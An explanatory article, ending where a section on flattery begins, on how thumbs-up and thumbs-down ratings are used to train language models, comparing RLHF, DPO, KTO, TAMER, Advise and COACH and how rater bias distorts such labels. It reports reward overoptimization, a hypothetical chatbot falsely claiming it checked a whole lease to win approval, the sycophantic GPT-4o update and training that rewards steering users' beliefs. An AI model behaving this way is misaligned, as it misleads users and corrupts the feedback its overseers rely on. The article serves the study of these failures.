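# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as quality labels in language model training

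## How language models are trained on people's ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are neural networks that continue a text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, and then on people's ratings of the answers it writes. Ratings are useful where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer is, as with tone, tact or the right amount of detail. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers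 now train on these checks as well as on examples and ratings.

### A thumb and a preference pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The chatbot answers, "Six minutes, then put it in cold water." The user tries this, likes the egg and presses thumbs-up. The developer's log now contains the prompt, the response and a label of "good". This binary label is unpaired because the log contains no second response to the same prompt to compare with the first.

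Most research on training from ratings has instead used preference pairs, which record which of two responses a paid annotator thought was better. For the egg question, the annotator might choose between the response above and "Between five and ten minutes, depending on taste". The pair shows only how the two responses compare, so both may be excellent or both useless. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, but it doesn't show what the rater was comparing that response with, if anything.

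Developers have a practical reason to use thumbs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the feedback companies get from users for free generally comes as thumbs, not comparisons. Each user gives few of them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, and found one on about 0.1% of messages. Meta had enough traffic to build a training set of a million labelled responses even at that rate.

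### The policy and its distance from the reference model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward that follows. The rule it uses to pick actions is called a policy. When a language model is trained this way, the model itself is the policy, and each action is a whole response. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns every possible response y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive pieces.

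Before training on ratings begins, developers set aside a frozen copy of the model. This is the reference model, π_ref. It already answers questions competently, and training on ratings should improve it without wrecking it, so developers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

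The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the reference model gives each of the two egg answers a probability of 50%, and training shifts the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a sense of scale, sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score changes a model's behaviour without training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the divergence of this procedure as log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

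### The two-stage recipe

In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model. This is a separate network, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, that gives a response to a prompt a single number r(x, y). To fit it to preference pairs, developers need an assumption about how such numbers produce choices, and nearly all of them take the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

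probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning the comparison. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to the egg question would leave the predictions unchanged. Preference pairs therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

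In the second stage the policy writes responses to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this stage, according to Lambert. The algorithm does not chase the score alone. It maximizes

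average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the number β sets the price of each nat of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

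π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. In words, the best policy is proportional to the reference model times exp(reward/β). To see why, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective, which turns into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_opt.

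In the egg example, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the answers score 1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a modest difference in score into near certainty. The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its score. Preference pairs can't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on that level. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because the change in Z(x) cancels the addition.

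Commercial training is more complicated because the score combines many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same training loop for ChatGPT, with signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the response, among others. The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its signals. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model's responses had become too sycophantic.

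### Training without a separate reward model

One cannot simply compute π_opt, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this, direct preference optimization (DPO). Solved for the reward, the formula for the best policy reads

r(x, y) = β · log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Any reward can therefore be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x), because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the formula uses only the difference between their rewards. The resulting formula for the annotators' choices contains only the policy and the reference model. Developers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, much as they would have fitted the reward model, without sampling responses during training. Each update makes the preferred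 response more probable and the other less probable, with a stronger effect for pairs that the current policy still ranks in the wrong order.

The implied reward of a response is log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more probable training has made the response (DPO multiplies it by β). In the example where the policy moved from even odds to 90% and 10%, the implied rewards are log 1.8, or 0.59 nats, and log 0.2, or −1.61 nats. Their average under the policy is 0.37 nats. This equals the KL divergence, which is defined as the average implied reward of the policy's own responses.

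DPO and the two-stage recipe are equivalent at the optimum, but real training runs stop before reaching it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of response pairs, constrain the policy on the responses in that set. They also showed that this constraint generally differs from a KL penalty on the responses the policy currently generates.

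DPO cannot use a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Z(x) cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) present Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method designed for unpaired labels. It compares the response's implied reward with a baseline instead of with a second response. The other option is to keep the two stages and train the reward model to predict the thumb, as Han and colleagues did with Meta's heart reactions.

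### One response or a whole conversation

In all of the above, an episode of training consists of one prompt and one response. Earlier turns of a conversation may be part of the prompt, but training ignores what the user types next. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull of the lever is a fresh start. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with sequences of actions, in which each action changes the situation for the next. The system maximizes the sum of the rewards over the sequence, so it can benefit from accepting a poor reward now to get better ones later.

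Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that when a request is vague, asking the user for details may work better than answering at once, but a rater who sees only that turn can hardly tell. Suppose the clarifying question gets no thumbs-up and the answer after it gets one, while an immediate answer would get a thumbs-up half the time and then end the conversation. Training on single turns favours the immediate answer, because its expected score is half a thumbs-up and the question's is zero. Multi-turn training favours the question because it adds up the thumbs-ups across the conversation. Shani and colleagues have raters compare two complete conversations instead of scoring individual turns.

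Rating each turn separately can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. In a simulation in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), where a language model played the user, training on single turns produced answers that were acceptable individually but harmful over a five-turn conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) covers multi-turn versions of both DPO and KTO. But training a model to maximize its total ratings over a conversation also rewards it for steering the user into a mood or belief that makes approval more likely.

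### Overoptimization and the exploitation of raters

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to honest, competent ratings of cooking answers. Longer answers usually got better ratings because they contained more of the steps people needed, so the reward model scores longer answers higher. When the developer trains a language model to raise that score, its answers first become fuller and better. With further training they become far too long, such as four pages on boiling an egg, and the score keeps rising even though any of the original raters would give them a thumbs-down.

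Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the measured score while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in almost the same way, as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO, even though DPO does not use a separate reward model.

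Suppose a user pastes in a ten-page lease and asks whether it contains anything unusual. The chatbot replies that it has checked every page and found nothing, but a clause on page seven lets the landlord keep the deposit for any reason. The user, who asked the chatbot to avoid reading the lease, is relieved and presses thumbs-up. If training on many such ratings makes unfounded reassurance more common, that is exploitation of raters, in which the policy gains approval through raters' errors or weaknesses instead of by giving better responses. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior brought approval.

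Showing the responses to the rater again distinguishes the two examples. The rater gives the four pages on eggs a thumbs-down, which exposes the reward model's mistake and, when added to the data, helps to correct it. But the reassurance about the lease gets another thumbs-up, so even a reward model that predicts thumbs perfectly would give it a high score, and collecting more thumbs from the same users would only confirm that score. Williams and colleagues therefore trace such behaviour to the imperfect feedback and expect it to appear whatever the training method.

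Overoptimization and exploitation do overlap. If the measured score is approval itself, a model that gets better at misleading users raises its score while quality falls, which counts as both. But the best-known measurements of overoptimization cannot show exploitation. Gao and colleagues, and later Aouad and colleagues, used a large reward model in place of human raters and also defined true quality as that model's score. The labels in such an experiment may contain random noise, but no response can earn approval by fooling the rater, because the rater's score defines quality.

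In both examples, training treats more approval as always better, subject to a penalty for drift. Researchers who had people train simpler agents with live praise and criticism suggested treating approval as a judgment that an action was right, rather than as a reward to accumulate. For a single response, it may not seem to matter which interpretation developers choose, since a thumbs-up should make that response more likely either way.

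## Approval read as reward, as a label of the right action, or as a comparison

Before chatbots, researchers had people train much simpler agents, such as game characters, simulated dogs and small robots. The trainer watches the agent act and presses a key for "good" or "bad". Each task takes many steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a square on a grid, and takes an action a, such as a move to the left, which leads to the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. An agent adds up all future rewards in full if γ = 1 and considers only the next one if γ = 0.

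Suppose an owner wants a virtual dog to walk along a path to the house, and praises it for each step toward the door. The dog could treat the praise as a reward to collect, as a label marking the step as the right action, or as a sign that the step was better than what it had been doing. The first "good" makes a step forward more likely under all three readings, but after a hundred, the dog's behaviour depends heavily on which reading it uses.

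### Praise as reward

The most direct way to use praise is to turn it into a number and add it to the task's own reward, which is called reward shaping. In Pac-Man, for example, the game might award 500 points for a win, and each "good" from the trainer might add 100. But the agent may learn to earn praise without finishing the task. If an owner trains a dog to walk into the house by giving it one point for each step toward the door and nothing for a step back, the dog can pace back and forth and collect an average of half a point per step indefinitely. Entering the house would end the walk and the praise. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit.

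A trainer could prevent these loops by giving every square a value and setting the dog's reward for each move to the new square's value minus the old one's. A step back would then subtract as much reward as the step forward had added, so any loop would total zero. Extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they have this form (with a small correction for discounting). Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) point out in *Policy Shaping* that live human feedback, which is often sparse and sometimes wrong, violates this condition.

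TAMER avoids the loops by ignoring future approval, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for agents that learn from the trainer alone, without any reward from the task. A TAMER agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer would approve of each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered a step's long-term effects when judging it, so the signal is "a direct label" on recent behaviour. TAMER therefore falls between reading approval as reward and reading it as a label, because it predicts approval as a quantity but doesn't accumulate it.

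In their 2012 work, Knox and Stone tested what happens when an agent accumulates approval over time. They took 19 models of trainers' approval from an earlier experiment with the mountain car, a simulated car that must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents to maximize the predicted approval at different values of the discount factor γ. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, although some had driven well early in training. Yet each collected more predicted approval per episode than it did with γ = 0, a result that resembles overoptimization.

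Those trainers had trained agents that chose actions only for immediate approval, and they might have praised a different kind of agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained a robot on a grid with γ already set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success at reaching the goal fell steadily as γ rose. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the reward key did little and only the punishment key worked. The approval models for 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, as did half of the models for trainers who had punished more than they praised.

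Such loops are common because people tend to give mostly positive reward. Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people from earlier experiments and found that 45 gave more positive reward than negative, including several whose Tetris-playing agents could barely clear a line. With γ = 1, a loop that yields any net positive reward is worth an infinite amount, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Even with γ = 0.99, a loop that yields 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Part of the problem is that the episode ends at the goal, which cuts off future reward. Knox and Stone (2014) later converted such tasks into continuing ones, which reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. People could then successfully train agents that look ahead.

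### Whether people mean praise as a reward

Positive circuits would be less of a worry if trainers planned their praise as a system of rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether they do. In their task, a virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and should walk up the left side and along the top to the house, avoiding four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated every possible step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

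Almost nobody's ratings would have worked as rewards to be maximized. A dog that walked up the path, cut back through the garden and returned to its starting point would have earned an average of 1.20 points per lap. Of the 39 people, 36 gave ratings that made at least one loop worthwhile for the dog, judging by what that person said dogs prefer. The wording of the scale made little difference. The figure was 36 of 40 when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 when it offered only praise and scolding. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), which first reported the main experiment, found only one participant whose feedback looked designed for a reward-maximizer.

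To test whether people would correct their feedback once they saw a dog running in circles, Ho and colleagues had three groups of 180 people train live algorithms. Some algorithms maximized reward, while others treated each rating as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. People easily trained the algorithms that treated ratings as evidence. The reward-maximizers learned to stay on the path but often failed to enter the house, because pacing the path earned more reward. Their trainers did not reduce the praise that kept them there. Simulated trainers that praised only reaching the house could teach every algorithm, so the reward-maximizers were able to learn the task. People who receive feedback seem to understand it the same way trainers do. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless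 punishment that carries a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

People differ in what they mean by praise. When Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 trainers by their pattern of ratings, 15 praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto a permitted tile, even one that led away from the house, so their praise meant roughly "allowed" rather than "this was the right move".

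Ho and colleagues also note that none of this would show up in a task with a single choice, such as pressing one of several levers once, because an agent that maximizes approval and an agent that treats approval as a label of the right action would press the same lever. A chatbot that gets a thumb for one response to one prompt faces the same kind of task. Even there, the two readings differ in how they handle wrong and conflicting labels, and Griffith and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this for the label reading.

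### Praise as a label of the right action

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, treats "good" as meaning that the action was the best one in that state, and "bad" as meaning that it wasn't. They assume that the trainer knows the right action, and that errors come from noise between what the trainer intends and what the agent receives. Each label is independently correct with probability C, called the consistency.

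Suppose an action has received p "good" labels and q "bad" ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is C^p · (1 − C)^q. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)^p · C^q. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the action is right = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

where D = p − q is the net number of "good" labels. With C = 0.8, each net label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. One net "good" gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94, and three give 0.98. Silence leaves D unchanged.

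Only the difference between the counts matters, so 50 "good" and 49 "bad" labels give the same 0.80 as a single "good". Trainers who are right 80% of the time would almost never split so evenly, so the split is strong evidence that C is wrong. The formula cannot use that evidence because C is fixed in advance. If an action has 60 "good" labels and 40 "bad" ones, a model that predicts average approval on a scale from −1 to 1, as TAMER's would once it had settled, gives it only 0.2 because the "bad" labels lower the average. Advise treats those 40 labels as noise and, with D = 20, computes a probability close to 1 that the action is right.

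The formula above allows several actions in a state to be right. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues added the assumption that only one is, which makes praise for one action count against the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

C^(D for a) · (1 − C)^(sum of D over all other actions)

In a state with four possible moves, one "good" for moving up raises the probability of that move from 25% to 57% and lowers that of each other move to 14%.

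Advise works alongside an agent that is also learning from the game's own score. That agent, a Bayesian Q-learner, keeps track of how uncertain it is about the long-run reward of each action, and so can estimate the probability that each one is best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to one:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) · π_F(a)

where π_R comes from the game's reward and π_F from the feedback. If experience favours left over right by 60% to 40%, and feedback favours right by 80% to 20%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the agent goes right 73% of the time. Multiplication is the correct rule if the two sources err independently. An uninformative trainer, with C = 0.5, gives every action the same probability and has no influence.

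In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer objected that a net count of labels is itself a value, which the method was supposed to avoid using. The authors replied that Advise uses the count only to estimate the probability that an action is right, and never mixes it with estimates of reward. The reply is fair, but that estimate depends heavily on C, the probability that a label is correct.

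Suppose the trainers are novices who misjudge a position, so that only 30% of their labels there are right, while C is still set to 0.8. After ten labels, the best move will on average have three "good" and seven "bad", which makes D = −4. The formula then gives it a 1/257 probability of being right, or about 0.4%, while a bad move with ten labels would typically reach 99.6%. More feedback makes the error worse, since a hundred labels would bring D to around −40. If C were set to its true value of 0.3, the same ten labels would give the best move a probability of 97%, because the formula would count each "bad" in its favour. Griffith and colleagues observe that enough feedback will lead the agent to the right action whenever C differs from 0.5, but this is true only if the agent's estimate of C is on the same side of 0.5 as the true value.

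### How Advise performed in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer, built from a hand-made list of the best action in every state. This let them control how often the trainer gave feedback and how often it was right. They used Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger on a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. Where a state had more than one best action, they put a small penalty on the extras so that the assumption of a single right action would hold.

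They compared Advise with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. Action biasing adds a bonus for praised actions when the agent chooses its move, but does not change the agent's estimates of reward. Control sharing sometimes chooses the move from the feedback alone. The scores below measure total reward over 300 games relative to the same learner without feedback. Zero means no improvement, and a negative score means the learner did worse with feedback.

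| Method | Pac-Man, feedback always given and always right | Frogger, same feedback | Pac-Man, feedback half the time, 80% right | Frogger, same feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise won clearly with perfect feedback. With moderate feedback it won in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it lost to action biasing and also scored slightly below reward shaping. When feedback was constant but only 55% right, Advise stayed close to zero in both games, while control sharing fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. (For this case and the one with rare but correct feedback, the paper's table prints settings that contradict its column titles. The titles fit the paper's discussion, so these figures follow them.)

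Positive circuits also appeared here. With reward shaping, the Frogger agent looped endlessly whenever a "good" was worth more than one point, so Griffith and colleagues had to keep the value at one. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost chased it away.

Some of Advise's advantage comes from having less to tune. The other methods need settings for the size of the reward and for how fast the trainer's influence grows and fades, and the best values change with the game. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, the feedback was almost useless to the other methods with their old settings, while Advise still helped. But in the main comparison Advise also had the correct value of C, the trainer's consistency, which nobody would know for real people. When Griffith and colleagues tried wrong values with a true consistency of 0.8,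 an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare. They did not test a trainer who is wrong more often than right.

### Human trainers, and what their silence means

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched videos of Pac-Man being played and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 and used the version of the formula that allows several right actions. They then measured the average score over 1,000 games for a learner using each person's labels.

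The learner scored higher with the volunteers' labels than with the simulated trainer's. On one board it averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with the simulated trainer's labels and 462 with the volunteers'. On a harder board the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated trainer knew one winning strategy and marked any departure from it as bad, even one that also led to a win, while the volunteers accepted several good ways to play. This supports the label reading but counts against the assumption of one right action per state, which would be even less plausible for a question with many good answers. The volunteers were also judging a small, familiar game in which mistakes are easy to see.

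People labelling Pac-Man's moves in videos gave no label 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues tried treating these silences as "good", as "bad" or as nothing, and "good" worked best, even with labels from people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. One explanation is that people usually stay quiet when things are going well. But the moves in the videos were also much better than random play, and the researchers found that labelling them all "good", without any human feedback, worked better than labelling them all "bad". Some of the benefit may therefore have come from steering the learner toward a competent player's moves.

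TAMER skips steps where the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left. Another algorithm, SABL, learns how often a particular trainer praises or criticizes, so it can also learn from silence. If a trainer comments on 90% of mistakes but only 40% of good moves, silence follows 10% of mistakes and 60% of good moves, so it is six times as likely after a good move as after a mistake. This requires trainers who give feedback often. Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts so rarely that nearly every response went without one, whatever its quality, so a missing heart is very little evidence about any one response.

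### Praise as a comparison with current behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner behaved before, whereas TAMER and Advise assume that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback throughout training. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, a detour that avoided the forbidden cells. On average, people praised the first step of that detour only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. On a scale from −50 to 50, their feedback averaged 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

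MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback estimates the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle move has an advantage of about +5 while the agent nearly always makes the worst move, but about −5 once the agent has learned to make the best one. The best move's advantage shrinks from about +10 to zero as the agent adopts it, so praise for it should fade.

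Their algorithm, COACH, puts the trainer's feedback f directly into a standard reinforcement learning update:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, α is the size of the update, and the last factor is the direction that makes action a more probable. Ordinary algorithms of this type have to estimate the advantage from rewards. In COACH the trainer supplies it. If the feedback really does equal the advantage, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under the same condition for a variant that spreads feedback over earlier actions. Positive circuits also lose their appeal. Averaged over the actions a policy actually takes, the advantage in any state is zero, so an agent that settled into a loop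 would stop receiving net praise for it.

People's praise doesn't fade that far. When Ho and colleagues had people train a dog that performed perfectly for seven straight days, praise for its correct steps declined but was still well above zero afterwards. The detour experiment doesn't quite fit either. A dog that had always taken the detour was neither improving nor getting worse, so the advantage of its first step was about zero, yet people marked that step down at least as heavily as they did for a dog that had been good. Trainers seem to have compared the dog both with its own past and with the behaviour they wanted.

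COACH worked on a small wheeled robot, which learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to exploit the method, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users. In a more instructive comparison, the trainer used TAMER on the same robot, first rewarding it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then training it to drive toward a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but drove off after getting a single reward. TAMER had treated this small reward as a corrected estimate of the value of staying still, and the new estimate was lower than the one for driving. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

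Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would give COACH less information than the sliders in these experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapted COACH to deep neural networks, limited feedback to −1, 0 and 1. Such a signal indicates whether to make an action more or less likely but not by how much, so a slight improvement and a great one receive the same feedback.

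If people judge by comparison, their labels also go out of date. One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised this about Advise, using the example of a rat learning to pull a chain. The experimenter first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise would add the early praise for approaching to the later criticism of the same action, and the two would cancel. Griffith and colleagues answered that feedback in their system only guides exploration, and that the agent eventually learns what each action is worth from the task's own reward. An agent trained on approval alone has no such reward to learn from. A thumbs-up that a user gave to an older, weaker chatbot may likewise have meant only that the response was better than usual. KTO compares each response with a reference point, but it computes that point from the models' probabilities,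 not from the user's expectations.

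## How well a thumb reflects the quality of a response

Griffith and colleagues' formula assumes that all labels have the same consistency, C, and that their errors are independent. If thumbs worked this way, a developer could make up for careless raters by collecting more ratings, because the errors would gradually cancel out. But if most people misjudge the same kind of response in the same direction, extra ratings only make the mistake look more certain.

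### Random error and shared error

Suppose several users rate the same response and the developer uses the majority rating. In one case, each user has a 70% chance of judging any response correctly, independently of the others. In another case, three quarters of the responses are easy to judge, and users get these right 90% of the time. The other quarter have a flaw that most people miss, and users get these right only 10% of the time. A single thumb is correct 70% of the time in both cases, since in the second case 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

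| Ratings per response | Majority correct if errors are independent | Majority correct if raters share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% |

When raters share a blind spot, the majority's accuracy levels off at 75%, because the majority is almost always right about the easy responses and almost always wrong about the flawed ones. A developer who checked individual thumbs against an expert's verdicts would measure 70% accuracy in both cases, and so couldn't tell them apart.

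If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand ratings is about as precise as the average of ten independent ones, and the average of a million is hardly more precise.

A chatbot's response rarely gets even one thumb, so in practice training averages thumbs across similar responses. If a thousand users each approve of a different flattering response, training makes flattery more common, much as if they had all rated the same one. Shared error therefore does the most damage when it favours something the model can add to its responses, such as a reassuring tone. An error that depends only on the prompt is less harmful because it doesn't change the optimal policy. For example, if people rate more generously when they chat about poetry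 than about tax, every response about poetry gains equally.

### Who rates, and how rarely

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in their sample had each made more than ten requests, but they rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least roughly two thirds of the developers never gave one. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

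When users rate few responses, the ratings can mislead even if they are all honest. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's responses, but rate only 1% of those they like and 5% of those they dislike. Only 44% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. The developer could still rank responses correctly if these two rates were the same for every user and every kind of response, because a better response would get a larger share of thumbs-up.

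The ranking can fail when some groups rate more than others. Suppose 90% of users are beginners who want detailed answers and rate 0.1% of the answers they get, while the other 10% are experts who want short answers and rate 2%. The experts would give 69% of the thumbs. Training on these thumbs would shorten the answers even though most users want detailed ones, and a larger sample from the same users would have the same bias.

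Praise can also mean different things on different services. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied praise and complaints in users' follow-up messages, rather than thumbs, in two datasets. WildChat comes from users who got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS comes from a site where visitors try out and compare models. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality on average than other prompts. In LMSYS, they were of the lowest quality, and many were attempts to make the model break its safety rules (jailbreaking).

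People who are affected by a chatbot but don't use it give no thumbs feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that companies should discuss the purpose and applications of language models with affected groups, rather than focusing on fitting outputs to users' preferences.

### Whether users can check what they rate

A thumb seems to reflect how satisfied the user is. In the Google logs, thumbs tended to match the tone of the user's next message, although only 32 turns had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative message. But Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased by a subtly wrong one.

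Users notice some mistakes at once, such as code that fails to run, but can easily miss others. Suppose a user asks how to delete inactive accounts from a database, and the chatbot gives a command without the condition that limits it to inactive accounts. The command deletes every account without showing an error message, so the user has no reason to press thumbs-down until somebody looks for a missing account. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used omissions like this one to create flawed answers for their experiments.

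Figures from ChatGPT fit the idea that users are happier where mistakes are harder to notice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large sample of automatically classified conversations. By mid-2025, positive follow-up messages were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was seven to one for self-expression, but only about two to one for technical help and multimedia. National Review also quotes the paper's finding that "Asking" messages, in which users want information or advice, were rated higher both by the classifier and in users' direct feedback.

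ChatGPT may be better at conversation than at debugging, or users may just notice its debugging failures sooner. They can see immediately that a program has crashed, while bad advice may take months to fail. The ratios of thumbs-up to thumbs-down can't separate these explanations. The overall level of approval is also hard to interpret. In Google's coding assistant, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because developers had to complain to get a better answer but had no similar need to send praise.

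A user may also judge a response by a preference missing from the prompt, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. Personal complaints are mostly random error, because the next person to ask for pasta may want meat, and such preferences largely cancel out across users. If most users share a preference, the model being trained should probably learn it.

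### Approval of agreement and flattery

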